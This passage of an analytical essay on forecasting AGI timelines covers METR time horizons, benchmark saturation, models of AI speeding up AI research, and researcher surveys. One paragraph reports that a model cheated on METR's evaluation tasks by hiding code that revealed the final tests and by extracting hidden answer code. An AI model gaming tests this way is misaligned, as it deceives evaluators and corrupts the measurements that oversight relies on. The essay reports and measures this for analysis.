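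The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Human time only loosely predicts whether a model will succeed. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Sixteen hours, and then a working week

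*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons of the models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the horizon of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
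| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated much faster growth for recent years. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold). The estimate since 2019 is the least consistent, because METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the new tasks.

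A forecaster has to decide which of these rates will continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, subtitled "Now 10x/Year", predicts that the fast rate will end in 2026 or 2027. Developers had only recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and they could multiply that spending quickly while it was a small part of their compute budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

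METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The only widely circulated figures are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

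This allows a rough test of the January trends on a model that METR had not used to fit them. In the six months between the test of Mythos Preview and the release of Astra, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 66 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 42 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 30 hours if it doubled every 196 days. A 40-hour working week is closest to the 131-day trend. But 16 hours was a minimum, METR had changed the tasks in between, and each measurement is uncertain enough to fit all three trends.

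### Extending the line to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A forecaster can use the waiting-time formula, *D* × log₂ *R*, to estimate when a model could do a task that long. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Starting from 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon, it takes a little over nine doublings.

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
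|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

Counted from March 2026, these waits end between late 2027 and spring 2031. The second row assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR has found to be nearly true so far.

None of these is a date for AGI, partly because nobody has shown that a one-year horizon is the right target. Starting from 16 hours, reaching a horizon of a month takes only half as many doublings as reaching a year. Most jobs consist of tasks much shorter than a year, so a system with a horizon of a few weeks might replace many workers if it could do every kind of task they do. But a system with a one-year horizon in software might still be unable to run a school. Forecasters of the automated coder also have to assume a target horizon.

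A year-long task is also hard to define. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Very little of an employee's work in a year is a single task in this sense. Most of it depends on colleagues, changing instructions and what the employee already knows about the project, none of which are involved in METR's standard tasks.

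Reliability also matters, because an employer would hardly accept a year of work with an even chance of failure. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept its present steepness, a model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, would reach 99% success only on tasks of about nine hours.

The result also changes quickly as new data come in. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and the doubling time was seven months. The same calculation would then have given 2031 as the date for a year-long task at 50% success. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written that year, argued that readers were wrong to take METR's study as confirmation of AGI within five years, when it was if anything evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. This was a fair reading of the data at the time. Later measurements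 made the calculated date between one and a half and nearly four years earlier, but did not change the gap between completing a long software task and AGI.

### Few long tasks, and a model that cheats

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". At the 131-day doubling time, the horizon takes about 16 months to grow from 5 hours to 66, so uncertainty about this one starting point can move an extrapolated date by more than a year.

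The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If every time in the suite were twice too long, every model's horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change, and the extrapolated date would be one doubling time later. Estimates that were too long mainly for the longest tasks would cause a bigger problem. The newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so they would be inflated and the trend would look steeper than it is. METR reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and has one of about 3 hours on the newer suite.

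When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would run on its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

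The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. It is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves the attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of what the model can do.

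METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few hard tasks can show whether a model would be useful in AI research, but they are much less helpful for extrapolating a trend.

### Whether human time is the right scale

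The research writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One of his two main complaints is that the tasks are unrealistic. As METR's own researchers acknowledged in their first study, a computer scores the tasks, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. His other complaint is that the figures for how long humans take come from what he calls a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

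METR largely accepts the complaint that its tasks are unrealistic. It describes them as "much cleaner" than real work and has found that models do worse on messier ones. It also says its times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an employee who knows the project. In response to doubts about whether the trend applies outside software, METR says it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

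This reply supports using the trend to measure progress, but makes the trend harder to convert into a date. Suppose models' time horizon on some necessary kind of work is a thousand times shorter than on software. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or more than three and a half years even at the 131-day rate. If AGI is defined as covering most cognitive work, its arrival depends on the fields where progress has been slow, but METR's main series consists of tasks from a field where it has been fast.

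Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raise a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the tasks, one of which has a 3,000-word specification for matching payments across time zones and currencies and took experts nearly 24 hours. But they object to measuring difficulty by human time, because different things are hard for people and machines. A calculator can almost instantly multiply two very long numbers, which would take a person hours, while language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

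Critics are right that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours, and METR says the same. But human time still has some use as a scale because it predicts success within METR's tasks. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and newer models succeed at longer tasks. The objection is much stronger against applying the scale to other kinds of tasks.

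Better evidence on this point has begun to come from inside AI companies. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, models that work on their own for long stretches, complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data and similar data from Google to estimate horizons for real work. It puts the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

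Part of the difference comes from whose working speed is used to measure a task's length. An expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so a task that METR rates at three hours might count as 20 minutes at OpenAI. Naam allows for this and finds that a gap remains. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

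At lower success rates, however, OpenAI's figures show fast progress. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings could be true if models are quickly getting better at completing hard tasks some of the time but are slow to become reliable on ordinary ones. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved, so neither trend comes from a fixed test.

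METR's November update partly addressed the critics' objections by including work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on work that a computer can check, but this is much harder when success takes months to appear or when experts disagree about it.

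METR has also tried measuring progress in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement, with the model cheaper below it and the person cheaper above. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure includes the cost of experiments and gives credit for partial progress, but METR has so far applied it to only one problem.

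### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground than METR's suite. Epoch AI collects models' scores on many benchmarks and assumes that each score depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. If *a* is 0.2, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model ten points below it should score 12%.

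The advantage of Epoch AI's scale is that it can compare two models that have not taken the same test. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have few useful tests in common, because the ones that challenged GPT-4 are trivial for Astra. But models released between them took both the older and the newer tests, and their scores link the two sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

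Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 167 on this scale. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to figures in the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures rely on tasks that a computer can score, so they could both miss the same weaknesses.

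Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show that progress has been steady, even if the trend line is straight. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 150 on the ECI is as large an improvement in ability as the step from 150 to 160. A different formula could rank all the models in the same order but produce a line that curves upwards or flattens out. Time horizons have the same problem, because a doubling from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller advance than a doubling from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

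A forecaster could live with this if somebody knew which score meant AGI, but no one has identified such a score on the ECI.

### How quickly benchmarks fill up

Benchmarks become useless for measuring progress once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a point researchers call saturation. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They also report many cases of contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data, so a model may score well partly from memory.

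FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. In September, 14 months after the original launch, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43, a score of 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

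A forecaster who doubted in 2025 that models would soon do such mathematics was badly wrong. But a score near 100% gives only a minimum for a model's ability, as METR's 16 hours did, and leaves the next model almost no room to score higher. The corrections made the test behind the last score slightly different from the one behind the first, but errors in the problems can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

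ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages what information it keeps. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it works. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on comparable terms.

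The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, and trend lines should use it too. The 99.9% is still a real result, because people who buy an AI system get the harness along with the model, and a definition of AGI need not distinguish between their contributions. But a score on these games can't establish whether the harness would help as much with an unfamiliar job. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, while the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

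## Forecasts that assume AI will speed up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that the causes of past progress will keep producing it at the same rate. That assumption may fail if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Better software would then be like having more or better researchers, who would improve the software faster. Many of the earliest predicted dates for AGI depend on this feedback loop.

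### The loop and the number that governs it

The simplest version of the loop has two equations:

S = C^r

dC/dt = S

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a fixed stock of chips can do, and C is the total research input so far. Each doubling of C doubles efficiency *r* times, so *r* measures the returns to research effort. The second equation assumes that AI does all the research and that research speed is proportional to labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so research input accumulates twice as fast.

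Each further doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new input as the one before, because the easier improvements come first. But the researchers supply that input twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, small differences in *r* have large effects:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
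|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6 years |

At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to only about nine years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so at some point researchers would run out of improvements and *r* would fall below 1, but the equations don't show when. An *r* of 0.8 still gives a thousandfold gain in 25 years, but the loop alone can't keep progress accelerating.

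The equations also apply only once AI does all the research. Until then, the work that still needs people limits how much AI can speed up research. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

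### Estimates of r, and the cost of experiments

To estimate *r*, economists compare the growth of research effort in a field with the growth of efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for several kinds of software and found values of about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Eth reviewed such evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson's later work used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates do not settle whether an accelerating loop will happen, because the low end of the range rules one out and the high end makes it very fast. They also come from human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly, so forecasters have to assume that the same returns hold when labour grows a thousandfold.

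The more heated dispute is about how much limited compute for experiments would slow research. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power α when the compute for experiments is fixed. The loop then accelerates only if *r* × α is greater than 1. At α = 0.5, doubling the labour makes research only 41% faster. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the last, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate.

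In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They found that labour replaces compute easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Four companies are too few to show which version is right.

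*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, responds to the objection that compute will be the bottleneck. It attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while compute was held constant, overall progress would still be about five times as fast. It adds that better researchers could get more out of each experiment. This is plausible, since human researchers differ a good deal in how well they choose experiments, but nobody has measured how much compute better choices could save.

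### Davidson's model of the last stretch

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the loop into a full economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He started with a training requirement for AGI like those in Cotra's report. His best guess was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. His best guess for an AI that could do only 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks was that training it would take one ten-thousandth as much effective compute. The other inputs were spending on chips and research, and the returns to research on hardware and software. In the model, AI adds to the research labour as it automates more tasks, so the next tasks are automated sooner.

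The main output of Davidson's model was the time AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra had assumed, a 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years to cross. Davidson's median was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one, because he expected investment and AI's contribution to research to speed up along the way.

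Davidson's model is therefore more useful for estimating how quickly AGI would follow an early stage of automation than for predicting when that stage will arrive. That date depends on the 10^36 FLOP requirement, which has the same weak foundation as the biological anchors.

### AI 2027 and titotal's objection

*AI 2027* combines a detailed story, in which AI automates coding and then AI research, with appendices of numerical forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, discussed both parts with the interviewer Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). To forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, the authors extrapolated METR's time horizons. They also estimated how long AI would take to master a set of research-engineering tasks and then overcome the gap between those tasks and real work. A separate forecast covered how much each milestone would speed up research.

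In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the dating model. Part of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. futurescouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* repeats titotal's complaints that the 10% came with no justification and no stated uncertainty.

This problem comes from the same arithmetic that gave nine years at *r* = 1.2. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits within 50 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes about 34 months. Starting from one minute instead adds only seven months, compared with 30 if every doubling took five months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed 10% cut and barely on the data about current AI systems. Going from one hour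 to a working year would take 43 months with a 5% cut and 28 months with a 15% cut.

Kokotajlo's group argued for some acceleration on the grounds that a person who can complete a one-year project can probably complete a two-year one without learning much that is new, so later doublings may be easier. This is a reason to consider faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 10%. According to futurescouting, the group engaged with the critique and moved their median estimates later by about a year and a half. They have since conceded much of the underlying point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead in August 2026, lists the disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions.

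### The AI Futures Model and its moving dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations from earlier that year with the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include research labour, compute for experiments and for training, and the effective compute needed for an automated coder. In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In the third, it improves itself with little human help. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and each run gives a date for each milestone.

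The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered the December version and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. Superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI or the automated coder, and the group has since updated its forecasts three times, so 2034 should not be read as a current date for either.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives four reasons: METR's new task suite, results for new models, a shorter doubling time for the horizon (four months in Kokotajlo's estimate instead of five and a half), and a lower target. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

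Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). On a steady trend, that brings the forecast forward by about six months at the new doubling time, or nearly nine at the old one. The whole shift was about a year and a half, so perhaps a third or more of it came from a change in his opinion about what the job requires, which he could not have learned from any measurement.

The assumed acceleration matters at least as much. The 80% horizon was about an hour and a half that spring, a little over ten doublings short of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, it would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median.

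In August the group added two other ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. For uplift, they extrapolate the amount by which the speed multiplier exceeds 1. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast has gained 0.5, and one who works three times as fast has gained 2, so going from the first to the second takes two doublings. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to the quantity in the feedback loop, but this method works only if someone can measure uplift.

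### Trials of coding and research speed

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

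METR began a larger follow-up that August with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR distrusted these numbers because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. Both choices would make AI look less helpful than it was. The first trial is therefore good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts and against trusting self-reports, but it is out of date as an estimate of how much AI speeds up developers.

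Faster coding also does not necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). One would expect this if the remaining steps, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, still happen at human speed.

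In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the view of Kokotajlo's group that AI will develop research taste after coding ability. The gap between the two is one of the hardest parts of the group's model to estimate.

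By September 2026 researchers were drawing different conclusions from such evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. In a paper of 28 September, 22 researchers reported that some tentative extrapolations showed AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to *Exame*'s *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026). The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the present and the second extends a trend. Ramez Naam disputes the trend and sees no sign of an intelligence explosion in OpenAI's figures for real research tasks. However, the slow growth he found was in reliable success. Occasional success has grown faster, and could be enough to speed up research if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise.

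### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much of the November 2026 news coverage of faster AI research is based on one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

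They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that scores on this index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

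This interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's further warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. But the estimate rose from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders who see only public models may notice an acceleration late.

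Evidence for the feedback loop depends as much on the cause of the acceleration as on its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's attribution largely on trust, and METR researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

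Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

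A rough calculation can compare the polls with the index. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold pace, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so all of that gain must come from algorithms. At the growth rates Alexander took from Epoch AI (3.6-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms), algorithms would have to be improving about 2.5 times as fast as before. If labour had really risen 12-fold, then α, the power that links labour to research speed, would be only about 0.37. The loop could then accelerate at fixed compute only if *r* were above 2.7, well above Davidson's central estimate. If the true gain in labour was nearer fourfold, α is about 0.66 and the threshold drops to about 1.5. So if the polled gain in labour is too high, extra labour would speed up research more than it seems to, and the loop would be more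 likely to take off.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

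### From a 1.7-fold pace to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to what most people mean by AGI, but stricter than some definitions, because the AI must outperform top experts at virtually every task.

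They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The automated share of Anthropic's research tasks follows its trend | late 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
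| A simple model of Davidson's, if software alone can sustain the loop | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well but are not independent. Most depend on Anthropic's data, and several use the staff's own reports or METR's estimate of the acceleration. An error in either source would change the dates in more than one row.

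The February 2027 date in the last row calls for particular caution. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a pace this fast by November. To get the date, Lifland and colleagues discarded nearly all the model's runs and kept the few that matched. This is a legitimate way to update if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but it is less convincing if the model was wrong. They suspect it was wrong but could not establish where. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold pace in May, the predicted date moved later. According to a comment quoted by Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo's group had been surprised in the other direction earlier in the year, when it estimated uplift at 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted.

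The result is also sensitive to METR's two estimates. If the 1.4-fold figure for all developers is closer to the truth and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace due to AI is 1.3 instead of 1.7. That is the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the 1.9-fold figure is right but AI accounts for only half of the increase, the pace due to AI is 1.45.

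Forecasters who accept METR's findings still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the timing of events.

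## Surveys of researchers and forecasting platforms

Every forecasting model relies on judgement for some of its inputs, such as how much compute AGI needs or how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete. Surveys and forecasting platforms instead ask people directly when AGI will arrive. Respondents can use anything they know, including factors no model includes, but nobody else can check how they reached their answers.

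### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It contacts everyone it can reach who recently published in certain leading venues, instead of choosing experts itself. The first two surveys drew on the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the later two drew on six venues. The figures for December 2024, which the researchers published only in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

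| Answers collected | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey gave 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, so the forecast date moved by one year in the first six years and by 18 years in the next two and a half. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as everyone else.

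The researchers who ran the survey analysed 1,580 of the responses, after removing people invited by mistake. Respondents gave the 2042 date nearly two years before it was published, and before GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 existed, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey also think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in these venues.

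Most of the people invited never answer, and they may think differently from those who do. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the results, one reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. As a rough illustration, if the 15% who answered in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the 85% who didn't would have given it 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5% and the date for even odds would be some years later.

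Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", respondents are offered payment, and 95% of those who answer one question finish the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had hardly thought about those effects gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome (5%) as the full sample.

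This is good evidence that the survey's risk figures did not result from worried people being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about the dates, which nobody tested in the same way. The clearest evidence about the dates suggests that they might have been slightly earlier if everyone had answered, because people who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

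### Fixed years, fixed probabilities and one curve

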